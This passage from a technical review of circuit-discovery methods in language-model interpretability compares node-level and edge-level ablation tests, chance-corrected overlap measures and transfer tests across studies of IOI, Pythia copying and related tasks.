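Makou and colleagues write that most circuit studies test whole components, but of the seven studies that Miller and colleagues surveyed, four test nodes and three test edges or paths. Recent work on automated search often tests edges. *MechRL* (2026), which trains a reinforcement-learning agent to remove edges from GPT-2 small, runs the clean prompt and overwrites every edge outside the circuit with its corrupted value. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes the same kind of run, while *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the corrupted prompt and restores only the selected edges. The mismatch is clearest in two earlier circuits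 that researchers traced by hand, one for IOI and one for Python documentation.

### Re-scoring the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit connection by connection, but they got their 87% score by ablating nodes, replacing their values at specific token positions with averages.

Miller and colleagues repeated the test with several changes:

| Change to the test | Effect on the logit difference recovered |
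|---|---|
| Keep the circuit's edges instead of its nodes | Substantially higher |
| Replace with values from one corrupted prompt instead of averages | Lower, though significant only for nodes |
| Ignore token positions | Consistently lower |
| Average over more corrupted prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts where the repeated name comes first | Higher |
| Average the percentages of individual prompts | Substantially higher |

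When the test kept edges at the specified token positions, the median score was well over 100%. This concerned the researchers because this version matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis better than any other they tried. They argue that such a score would have made Wang and colleagues less confident and might have led them to include different edges.

The 87% and the median aren't directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 1 on one prompt and 7 on another, while the circuit's is 2 and 6. Both average 4, so the circuit gets 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt instead gives 200% and 86%, which average 143%. This doesn't explain the difference between nodes and edges, though, since Miller and colleagues also compared the two while keeping the rest of the test the same.

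Scores also varied widely between prompts. Even in the node-level test, the middle half of the scores could span about 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. These extreme scores probably come from prompts where the full model rates the right name only slightly above the wrong one, so the calculation divides by a number close to zero.

Part of the difference between node and edge scores may also depend on how one converts the original account, which mostly describes connections between groups of heads, into a list of edges.

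### The documentation circuit, and what a replacement value adds

Heimersheim and Janiak published the circuit for the Python documentation task in 2023. They too described the circuit's edges and token positions but scored it by nodes, at all positions. They measured the share of prompts on which the right argument name has the highest logit, a score that can't exceed 100%.

Miller and colleagues retested the circuit using edges instead of nodes. It scored worse than in the original test when they kept the corrupted values, and better when they used average values. Only the first result isolates the effect of switching from nodes to edges, because the second also changes the replacement values. Still, an edge-level test could have made Heimersheim and Janiak either more or less confident in their circuit, depending on the replacement values.

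One possible reason is that corrupted values can add misleading information as well as remove the original. The corrupted prompts use different argument names, so every replaced edge may carry evidence for a wrong name, while an average carries little evidence for any particular one. Miller and colleagues saw a clear case of this with a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Replacing everything in the model with averages gave about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. Replacing everything with values from a prompt about an athlete in another sport gave 0%, because the model received evidence for the wrong sport. The circuit also scored 0% in that test, although the people who found it were looking for where the model recalls the fact and didn't claim to have a full circuit.

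The documentation circuit scored low when it was limited to its specified token positions, whether the test kept nodes or edges. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that important computation happens at positions the published circuit leaves out. The original test kept the circuit's heads at every position, so it couldn't have detected this.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Makou and colleagues compared the two tests on circuits found by an automated search. They wanted to know whether a model uses different circuits for rare and common words in the same task.

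Their task is to copy a token from earlier in a random sequence. A prompt contains five tokens, a target, ten unrelated tokens and then the first five again, so the right continuation is the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated five tokens with others. In four conditions, all the tokens in a prompt come from a single band, defined by how often a word occurs in Pythia's training text. A fifth condition mixes the four bands in proportion to word frequency. The researchers used only lowercase words and matched the bands for word length.

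They ran ACDC on three separately drawn datasets for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models. This produced 75 circuits and took about 736 GPU-hours, including the search for suitable thresholds. They call the edges that appeared in the circuits for all five conditions the universal core. The table gives edge-level accuracy for the complete circuits and for this core.

| Model | Edges kept by ACDC | Complete circuits | Universal core |
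|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 30.9% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Pythia-160m | 12.3% | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Pythia-410m | 4.4% | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Pythia-1b | 9.1% | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2.8% | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Accuracy is at least 0.93 in every band for the four larger models, so their complete circuits preserve most of the behaviour. Removing any of the 75 circuits reduces accuracy to 0.0044 or less. Pythia-70m is a weaker test because the full model gets only 30% to 67% of the prompts right.

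### How much the node-level test adds

Across the five models, the core's accuracy ranged from 0.51 to 0.99 in the node-level test and from 0.12 to 0.62 in the edge-level test. The gap was smallest in Pythia-70m (0.22) and largest in Pythia-1.4b (0.85). In Pythia-1.4b, the core scored about 0.97 at node level, higher than the complete circuits it came from scored at edge level.

This is possible because the core has lost many edges but few nodes. It still covers between 48% and 91% of the circuits' nodes. The node-level test restores all connections among the nodes that send a core edge, including those that ACDC removed from every circuit.

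The gap of 0.22 to 0.85 applies only to the core, although Makou and colleagues sometimes describe it as an inflation of circuit accuracy in general. The complete circuits in the four larger models average about 0.80 or more at edge level in every band. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so a node-level test could raise those averages by at most about 0.20.

The node-level test would still be a poor check on such circuits, because it would ablate so little that even a random set of edges might score well. One of the Pythia-1.4b circuits has 2,097 of the model's 80,581 edges. A random set of that size would include at least one edge sent by about 89% of the model's heads and MLP blocks. Keeping every edge those components send would preserve about 98% of the model's edges. At edge level, however, each of the 75 circuits beat all 100 random sets of the same size.

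### Do different edges mean different mechanisms?

The circuits seem to depend on word frequency when compared by their edges alone. In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits for the same frequency band share on average 38.5% of their distinct edges, and two circuits for different bands share 36.6%. The difference is small but statistically reliable in all five models. Larger models also have a smaller universal core.

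Makou and colleagues tested whether these differences matter by adding the edges selected for one band to the core and measuring the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others. Transfer efficiency is the gain on the other bands divided by the gain on the band the edges were selected for.

| Model | Gain on the same band | Gain on other bands | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.122 | 0.099 | 81% |
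| Pythia-160m | 0.304 | 0.282 | 93% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.450 | 0.434 | 96% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.513 | 0.485 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.756 | 0.733 | 97% |

So edges selected for rare words help almost as much with common words, and vice versa. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.03. The researchers call the pattern "phantom specialization", meaning that the circuits look specialised but behave alike.

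The paper's description of this test conflicts with its results. It defines the added edges as those that appear in only one condition, but the gains in the second column match, to two decimals, the whole difference between the core and complete circuits in every model. The paper also reports that edges from a single condition contribute almost nothing to that difference, while edges found in at least three of the five conditions account for at least 99% of it in the four larger models. The test therefore seems to have added all of a circuit's edges outside the core. If so, broad transfer is less surprising, because many of the added edges also belong to the circuits for other bands.

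Running complete circuits on other bands avoids this problem. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands. Circuits for the more common bands averaged 90.7% on their own bands, slightly lower than the rare-word circuits did there, and scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. The rare-word circuits are also larger, with about 2,500 edges compared with about 2,100, which seems a better explanation than rare words needing specialised components.

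Repeated searches within one band gave equally varied circuits. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits for a band. Yet across the five models, a circuit's average accuracy on data from another draw was 99.0% to 101.7% of its accuracy on data from its own draw. One ACDC run therefore can't show whether an edge is essential or replaceable.

A small advantage for the same band remains, between 0.016 and 0.029 in accuracy, and it is statistically significant in all five models. Makou and colleagues attribute it to resampling because it disappears when they ablate with zeros. But zero ablation reduces the three largest models to near-chance accuracy, which leaves almost nothing to compare. With mean ablation the advantage isn't significant, but in those three models it is larger than with resampling, at 0.05 to 0.07. The data support the claim that the circuits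 are mostly interchangeable but don't rule out weak specialisation.

### Could the study have detected a real difference?

Finding no difference means little if the method can't detect one, so Makou and colleagues built a task in which the model has to use two rules. The first token of the prompt is a cue that determines which rule applies. The model must either copy from the prompt, as in the main task, or ignore the prompt and answer from a table it memorised in training.

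They trained ten small transformers, seven of which learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the attention heads in the later layers damaged copying but not recall from the table, and ablating the MLP blocks did the opposite. The two rules therefore used different components in these six models. The researchers then applied the same search and transfer tests to them:

| Comparison | Shared edges | Transfer |
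|---|---|---|
| Two circuits for the same rule | 79% | Accuracy ratio of 0.999 |
| Circuits for different rules | 21% | Efficiency of −0.06 |

The negative value means edges specific to one rule slightly hurt performance on the other. So the method can detect a clear separation between mechanisms. It might miss a subtler one, and few naturally trained models are likely to divide two rules this neatly between attention heads and MLP blocks.

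In another check, which didn't use circuits, the researchers took the residual stream at the final token of one prompt and inserted it into a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the first prompt at least 94% of the time when they used the best layer. Swaps between prompts from the same band did no better.

They also repeated the comparison with edges ranked by EAP-IG. At the same size as the ACDC circuits, these edges recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy in the four larger models. They chose the highest-scoring edges without ensuring that these formed connected routes, which may explain the low accuracy. They therefore tested larger EAP-IG circuits that recovered at least half of the model's accuracy and had 1.5 to 5 times as many edges. The same-band advantage was at most 4.6 percentage points but positive in all five models, which again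 suggests that transfer is broad but slightly incomplete.

The second task was subject–verb agreement, with prompts such as "The curtains near the scaffold", after which the model should prefer "are" to "is". Transfer efficiency for another 75 circuits was 94% to 99% across the three bands matched for word length. Only Pythia-410m showed a significant same-band advantage, of 1.9 percentage points. The circuits for rare words were not systematically larger this time. The researchers did not run the node-level test on this task, so their evidence for the gap between the two tests comes from one task and one family of models.

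Each of these circuits keeps an edge at every token position or at none. If two bands use the same edge at different positions, a transferred circuit keeps it at both, which could make transfer look better than it is. The researchers found that the gradient scores of shared edges were spread over positions slightly differently between bands, but they did not search for position-specific circuits.

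### Why more edges can raise one score and lower another

The node-level test keeps at least as many edges as the edge-level test, but it gave a higher score in Pythia and a lower one for IOI. Neither Miller and colleagues nor Makou and colleagues tested why, so the following explanation is an inference.

A test that keeps every edge runs the full model, so as a test keeps more edges, its score must end up at the full model's value. The score for the core in Pythia-1.4b starts far below that value and must rise at some point, while the score for the edge-level IOI circuit starts above it and must fall. The change need not be steady, and the IOI score seems to drop below 100% before returning to it.

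In Pythia, the extra edges probably complete routes that help with copying. For example, the core may lack an edge that feeds an induction head because several edges can do the same job and each search kept a different one.

In the IOI circuit, the extra edges may also restore paths that lower the right answer's logit. Two of the 26 heads lower the logits of the names they attend to. If the edge list omits some of the inputs that activate these heads, they will suppress the right name less in the edge-level test than in the full model. Hanna and colleagues point out that a circuit can be faithful and still lack components that inhibit performance.

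The backup heads are a second possible explanation. If an edge-level test keeps the name movers' edges to the logits but corrupts their edges to the backup heads, the backups may respond as if the name movers were missing. Both groups would then promote the right name together, as in the compensation network, where cutting one edge raised the output from 1 to 2. Researchers could check both explanations by restoring the omitted edges one group at a time and measuring which groups lower the logit difference.

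Only some measures can show such an excess. Accuracy on the copying task can't exceed 1, but a logit difference has no upper limit. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports an IOI circuit with a logit difference of 3.62, compared with 3.55 for the full GPT-2 model, and describes this as outperforming the model. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), which studies sentences that invite a wrong first reading, reports a far larger excess in a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48, where 1 would match the model.

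If the goal is to describe the model, a score of 120% is as much of an error as one of 80%. Researchers have handled this differently:

- *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* accepts the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%, a rule that sets no upper limit.
- *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of how models check arithmetic, starts with the 100 highest-scoring edges and adds 20 at a time until the circuit recovers between 99% and 101% of the logit difference.
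- *MechRL* uses KL divergence, which treats any departure from the full model as an error. Its score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a circuit with no edges.

The second rule prevents a large average excess, but it could also stop at a circuit whose errors happen to cancel.

### Should the test match the claim?

Miller and colleagues propose that researchers test a circuit at the level at which they specify it. They would test a circuit made of edges by ablating edges, and one that names token positions at those positions. This seems right, because listing particular edges implies that the other connections aren't needed. A node-level test keeps many of those connections, so it can't provide evidence that the circuit works without them.

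The same reasoning supports testing claims about nodes at the node level. The claim that 26 heads are enough for a task doesn't specify their connections, so the appropriate test keeps all of those heads' outputs. A failure at the edge level would count only against a particular list of edges.

Makou and colleagues recommend edge-level scores as the main measure for any comparison of circuits, with node-level scores as an upper bound. But a node-level score can be lower than the edge-level score. This happened with the IOI circuit, and it can happen in a network of three components when routes have opposing effects. A node-level score is better understood as the score of a different circuit, one that includes every connection between the selected components.

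Reporting both scores would be more informative than reporting either alone. The second test takes only one more run per prompt, and the difference between the scores measures the combined effect of the connections the circuit leaves out. In Pythia-1.4b, the difference of 0.85 shows that the core contains nearly all the components needed for copying but lacks many of the necessary connections.

Matching the test's level to the circuit's still leaves other choices open. The documentation circuit looked better or worse at edge level depending on the replacement value, and Miller and colleagues acknowledge that no single value is clearly correct. An edge-level score therefore still has to be reported with the replacement value, token positions and measure used.

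## Do shared nodes and shared edges support the same conclusions?

Shared nodes and shared edges often support different conclusions. Two circuits can share most of their nodes but almost none of their edges, so the node comparison may suggest that they use the same mechanism and the edge comparison that they use different ones. Neither conclusion follows from the overlap alone, because the shared nodes may be connected differently in each circuit, and the differing edges may be interchangeable routes for the same computation.

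The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union. It divides the number of units in both circuits by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose two circuits contain the same two heads, $a$ and $b$. In one, the input feeds $a$, which feeds $b$, which feeds the output. In the other, the heads work in parallel, each reading the input and writing to the output. The circuits share all their nodes but only two of their five distinct edges, or 40%.

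It is just as easy to make the opposite error and treat low edge overlap as evidence of different mechanisms. Suppose each step of one mechanism can use any of $k$ equivalent edges, and each search keeps one of them at random. Two searches will then agree on about one step in $k$, so the edges they share will be about $1/(2k-1)$ of all the edges found by either search. With ten equivalent edges per step, that is about 5%, even though both circuits describe the same mechanism.

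### How much overlap would chance produce?

Raw overlaps at the two levels aren't comparable, because circuits usually keep a much larger share of the nodes than of the edges. If one circuit keeps a share $p$ of the available units and another keeps a share $q$, random choices would put a share $pq$ in both and $p+q-pq$ in at least one. The overlap expected by chance is therefore about

$$J_{\text{chance}} = \frac{pq}{p+q-pq}$$

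Two circuits that each keep 70% of the nodes would overlap by 54%, while two that each keep 3% of the edges would overlap by 1.5%.

This matters for the most striking result on the subject. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 small for pairs of circuits that do the same task with as few edges in common as possible. They used DiscoGP with masks on edges only, and required each circuit to work with everything outside it set to zero. After finding a first circuit $R$, they searched again with an added penalty on its edges:

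$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

Here $|E|$ is the number of edges in the model, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is between 0 and 1 and is higher when the mask is more likely to keep edge $e$. The search still rewards accuracy, sparsity and completeness, so it looks for a good circuit that avoids the first one.

They did this for IOI, Python documentation and seven grammar datasets. Node overlap ranged from 49% to 93%, and edge overlap from 4% to 11%. The table shows five of the nine tasks, along with the node overlap expected by chance, calculated from the share of nodes each circuit kept.

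| Task | Nodes kept by each circuit | Node overlap | Node overlap by chance | Edge overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 67.7%, 73.0% | 64.2% | 54.1% | 4.1% |
| "Herself" or "himself" | 62.8%, 76.0% | 62.1% | 52.4% | 6.2% |
| Singular or plural noun | 57.9%, 54.2% | 55.3% | 38.9% | 5.8% |
| The same, irregular nouns | 51.1%, 60.4% | 49.0% | 38.3% | 6.2% |
| Python documentation | 89.0%, 88.0% | 93.0% | 79.4% | 11.0% |

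Much of the node overlap is unavoidable. Two circuits that keep 67.7% and 73.0% of the nodes must have at least 40.7% of all nodes in common. Across the nine tasks, the node overlap is only 4 to 18 percentage points above chance.

The edge overlap is also above chance. The two IOI circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's 32,491 edges. Random sets of those sizes would share about 46 edges, an overlap of 1.9%. These circuits share 96, about twice as many, even though the search penalised every shared edge. Chen, Jin and colleagues nevertheless describe the overlap as close to chance. For the other eight tasks, the overlap is roughly 4 to 10 times the chance level, assuming the circuits are as dense as the average for their task.

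Whether nodes or edges show more sharing depends on how we correct for chance. The IOI circuits' node overlap is 1.2 times the chance level and their edge overlap is 2.1 times, so by this ratio the edges seem to share more. As a fraction of the distance from chance to the highest overlap possible for circuits of these sizes, the nodes seem to share more, at about 26% compared with about 2.5% for the edges.

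### Are the low-overlap circuits separate mechanisms?

Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that a task has no single privileged mechanism in the model. In their view, several distinct mechanisms are active in normal operation, unlike the backup heads that take over after an ablation. Their results show that many different sets of edges can pass the same tests, but it is less clear that the model contains separate mechanisms matching those sets.

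The completeness test gives one reason to doubt that the two IOI circuits are independent mechanisms working in parallel. When the researchers removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between the two names, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges were still in place. An independent second circuit should have preserved the behaviour. Either the 96 edges it shares with the first are essential, or it works only when most of the surrounding model is also switched off.

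Repeated searches also find circuits in the same region of the graph. In 20 searches for IOI circuits from different random starting points, 20 edges appeared in every circuit, and the circuits together used 6,560 edges. Random circuits of the same size would have no edge common to all 20 and would together use about 15,000. Penalising overlap reduced the common edges to 11 and increased the total to 7,382, still only 23% of the graph.

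The smallest circuit shows how a subgraph can succeed by a mechanism the full model may not use. Its three edges run from the embedding to the first MLP block, from that block to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the logits. On its own, the circuit ranks the right name first on 86.7% of prompts, which is surprising because head 10.7 normally lowers the logits of the names it attends to.

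A likely explanation is that setting the head's query and key inputs to zero makes it attend equally to every position. In the sentence about John and Mary, the head would then lower the score for "John" twice and for "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" ahead. If so, the circuit solves the task by counting names, using an attention pattern that zero ablation created. Chen, Jin and colleagues don't test this explanation.

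The researchers test whether the three edges are indispensable. Removing all three from IOI circuits they had already found reduced average accuracy to 52.3%. When they excluded the edges from the search, it found no IOI circuit with accuracy above 80%. The search succeeded without the edges only when the researchers split the prompts into two tasks, one where the right name comes first and one where it comes second. They take this success as evidence that the edges aren't essential. However, the separate tasks are easier, because a circuit could solve the first by always choosing the first name.

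The training objective also has a large effect on how much circuits overlap. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran Edge Pruning from different random starting points with two objectives. The lowest overlap between any two IOI circuits was 34% when the circuits had to match the model's full output distribution, and 6% when they only had to favour the right answer. For documentation, the figures were 34% and 11%. They attribute the higher figures to edges that preserve the overall output instead of serving the task. An equally plausible explanation is that ranking two names is a weak requirement, which many subgraphs can meet without resembling the model's computation.

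Méloux and colleagues had already examined uniqueness formally in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using simple models and tasks. Chen, Jin and colleagues add a proof meant to cover transformers. It assumes that each unit makes a fixed contribution to the output, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its units' contributions. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable sums, at least two circuits must have nearly the same effect.

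The proof is weaker than the experiments, for two reasons. First, it shows that two circuits agree with each other but assumes that they also agree with the full model. Second, the units labelled edges in the proof are whole outputs of heads or MLP blocks, so they are nodes in the terms used here. GPT-2 small has 156 such units, and there are about $6 \times 10^{45}$ ways to keep 78 of them. If each unit's contribution is at most as large as the tolerated error, and the output is one number per prompt, the proof allows for up to $157^n$ distinguishable sums on $n$ prompts. Beyond 20 prompts, this exceeds the number of circuits, so the guarantee no longer holds.

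### Do edges change more than nodes during fine-tuning?

The same problem of scale affects comparisons of one model at different times. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning leaves most of a circuit's nodes in place but changes many of its edges. Earlier studies found that fine-tuning mainly strengthens existing circuits, but they used tasks the models already did well.

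The new study fine-tuned Pythia-1.4b on five kinds of arithmetic problem on which it started with 16% to 40% accuracy. It used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. At the start and at ten later checkpoints, the researchers found a circuit with EAP-IG, keeping 5% of the edges. Their measure of change is not a Jaccard index but a rate:

$$\text{change rate} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}{n N}$$

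Here $c_i$ is the number of nodes or edges that enter or leave the circuit in the $i$-th of the $n$ steps between checkpoints, and $N$ is the number in the initial circuit. The rate for edges was two to three times the rate for nodes on three tasks: addition and subtraction, number sequences, and least common multiples.

A difference in this direction would appear even if the edges changed at random, because a node stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does. In Pythia-1.4b, a circuit with 5% of the edges has at least 4,000, or about ten outgoing edges for each head and MLP block. If a new search replaced 30% of the edges at random, a node with ten edges would have about a six in a million chance of losing them all. The rate also counts an edge that leaves and later returns as two changes, though the first and last circuits both contain it.

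To show that fine-tuning rewires the circuit, one would need to compare the change rate with the variation between repeated searches on the same checkpoint. Wang, Hu and colleagues measured something close to that variation when they altered 10% to 90% of the prompts and calculated the Jaccard index of the edges before and after, but the change rate doesn't subtract it.

The edge changes also helped improve training, which is better evidence that they are meaningful. The researchers gave larger LoRA matrices to the five layers whose edges had changed most. Accuracy on number sequences was 92.2%, compared with 81.7% when they chose the five layers at random. On addition and subtraction it was 82.7%, compared with 77.5%, and the other three tasks showed smaller gains. So edge changes carry some information about where the model learns. This doesn't show that edges are more informative than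 nodes, because the comparison didn't include layers chosen by node changes.

### What does it mean when two tasks share heads?

High node overlap is more informative when both circuits are sparse. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) used path patching to compare IOI with a task about coloured objects in GPT-2 Medium. A typical prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of the pencil.

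The two circuits shared 25 heads. Four more appeared only in the IOI circuit and three only in the colour circuit, so the Jaccard index is 25/32, or 78%. Each circuit contains fewer than 8% of the model's 384 heads, so two random circuits of the same sizes would have an index of about 4%. Circuit size therefore doesn't explain this overlap, though it does explain much of the node overlap in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*.

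Even so, the two circuits use the shared heads somewhat differently. Both begin by detecting a repeated word and end with mover heads copying the answer. In between, the IOI circuit has inhibition heads, while the colour circuit has "content gatherer" heads, which pass the identity of the object being asked about to the mover heads. The shared mover heads therefore receive input from different heads in each circuit, a difference that the 78% figure doesn't measure.

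Merullo and colleagues then tested the missing connection. The inhibition heads were active in the colour task, but they spread their attention over all the colour words and slightly hurt performance. Making three inhibition heads and one negative mover head behave as they do in IOI raised accuracy from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the later heads responded as expected from the IOI circuit. This is much stronger evidence for a reusable mechanism than the overlap, because it shows that the connection from inhibition heads to mover heads also works in the colour task.

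Tasks can also share components that almost any task needs. To test this, Li and Subramani measured how much more accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit than it loses on average when they ablate the circuits of five other tasks. They call this difference the specificity gap. They built each prompt's circuit from the highest-scoring 10% of nodes, and the task's circuit from the nodes found for at least half of 1,000 prompts. They also measured consistency, the share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.

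| Nodes | Scoring method | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of whole components were therefore stable across prompts, but ablating them damaged other tasks almost as much as their own. Neuron circuits were specific to their task, but few neurons recurred from one prompt to the next. The 4% that did recur is still well above chance, because if each circuit were a random 10% of neurons, practically no neuron would appear for half of 1,000 prompts. Ablating this small recurring set usually damaged the task, although it left IOI accuracy unchanged.

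The component circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 56% on average. Circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task overlapped by only 23%. Changing the scoring method thus altered the list of components more than changing the task did. It would be a mistake to attribute the difference between circuits from two separate studies to the tasks.

Li and Subramani argue that earlier studies of head reuse don't distinguish a shared algorithm from components that every task needs. This criticism is fair for overlap figures but applies less to the repair experiment, which tested what the heads do. Also, much of the overlap Li and Subramani found comes from MLP blocks, which Merullo and colleagues left out of their comparison. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were MLP blocks.

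Both of their levels consist of nodes. Comparing edges could show whether tasks that share MLP blocks connect them differently, but the low consistency of neurons suggests that edges, which are also finer units than blocks, might vary between prompts too.

### Can one edge carry different information?

Edges can hide differences in the same way as nodes, because one component can send another several kinds of information. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, divide connections further into signals. They start from the score that decides how strongly a head at position $d$ attends to position $s$:

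$$x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_d^\top u_k)(v_k^\top x_s)$$

The matrix $\Omega$ combines the head's query and key weights, and the right-hand side is its singular value decomposition. Each $k$ indexes a separate channel through which earlier components can influence attention. A signal is the part of one earlier component's output that lies along one channel. The method, ACC++, estimates how much each signal contributes to the attention weight, then removes signals from the calculation, strongest first, until the weight falls below a threshold. It repeats this for the heads that produced the signals.

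A circuit can be traced for a single prompt from one forward pass, without a corrupted prompt. For IOI in GPT-2 small, circuits traced this way have an average of 85 nodes and 154 edges. They fall into clusters that depend mainly on the order of the names, while in Pythia-160M the clusters depend more on small changes in wording. Heads also receive systematically different signals in different clusters.

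The dependence on name order is consistent with the finding that circuits without the three-edge core appeared only after the prompts were split by name order. Both results suggest that IOI may not be a single task for GPT-2 small, though splitting the prompts also makes shortcuts possible.

Franco and colleagues also compared IOI prompts in four languages. The circuits reused the same components, but the signals were often specific to a language. Comparing only the nodes would therefore suggest a common mechanism and miss the evidence that the mechanisms are at least partly separate.

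Some of this difference is expected with smaller units. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 channels, so dividing an edge into signals lowers the overlap expected by chance. But the distances between the circuits were also consistent with how closely the languages are related, and arbitrary choices among equivalent signals wouldn't produce that pattern. This evidence is limited because four languages give only six pairs. The method also traces only what determines where heads attend, not what they copy from there.

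### Which tests separate different wiring from arbitrary choices?

Chen, Jin and colleagues found that two DiscoGP circuits extracted for the same task from different random starting points overlapped by only 18.5% to 26.4%. With this method, an edge overlap of 20% between two tasks would therefore not be evidence that the model uses different mechanisms for them.

ACDC's circuits vary less, but how much they vary depends on the replacement value. When the researchers used corrupted values and changed only the order in which ACDC tested heads within each layer, all the IOI circuits shared 174 edges, about half of the average circuit. With zeros, the shared edges made up only 14% of the average circuit.

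Transfer tests, like the one on the Pythia copying circuits, can show whether such differences matter. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, created variants of four tasks that differ in wording, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant with EAP-IG, keeping 5% of the edges, and tested it on the others. The loss from using variant $i$'s circuit on variant $j$ is

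$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

where $f(C, D)$ is the faithfulness of circuit $C$ on dataset $D$. They counted a transfer as a failure if this loss was larger than the noise from sampling the test prompts.

| Outcome | Pairs of variants | Median edge overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 | 54% |
| Only one transfers | 86 | 55% |
| Neither transfers | 7 | 45% |

Edge overlap was lowest when neither circuit transferred, but it didn't distinguish the other two outcomes. It can't reveal one-way transfer, because the Jaccard index is the same in both directions. The circuits in each pair also have the same number of edges, so size doesn't explain why only one transfers.

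The clearest differences came from a task in which Qwen2.5-7B predicts which object is in a given box. Circuits for neighbouring positions in the list shared 60% to 76% of their distinct edges, and circuits for the first and eighth positions shared 41%. The circuit for the first position had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. The Pythia copying circuits for words of different frequency shared only about 37% of their edges but were mostly interchangeable. Circuits with similar edge overlap can therefore differ in whether they work on each other's prompts.

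These studies used different search methods and measures, so the two overlaps aren't strictly comparable. Rai and colleagues estimated only the noise from the choice of test prompts. A second search on new prompts from the same variant might have produced a circuit that transfers better or worse. Such noise could explain any single failure more easily than it could explain the steady decline with distance between positions.

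Taken together, the tests allow the following readings. "Between" means circuits for different conditions, and "within" means repeated searches for the same condition.

| Edge overlap | Transfer | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Between about equal to within | Works both ways | Interchangeable routes |
| Between lower than within | Works both ways | Different edges that do the same job on these prompts |
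| Between lower than within | Fails both ways | Different mechanisms |
| Between about equal to within | Fails | A few important edges differ, or one circuit is incomplete |

Successful transfer can still be misleading if a circuit contains more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B using an equal mix of addition and box prompts. The mixed circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as good as the circuit found for each task alone. But the separate addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the separate box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% belonged to both separate circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the box circuit and 2% to neither.

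High faithfulness on both tasks therefore didn't mean that the tasks used the same mechanism. Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by their edge scores before the search and finding a circuit for each group, treating the groups as hypotheses to test. Another check is to ablate the edges found in only one task's circuit and see which task's performance drops, as Li and Subramani did with nodes. Of their six tasks, only addition had exclusive components that were clearly specific to it. Ablating them removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.
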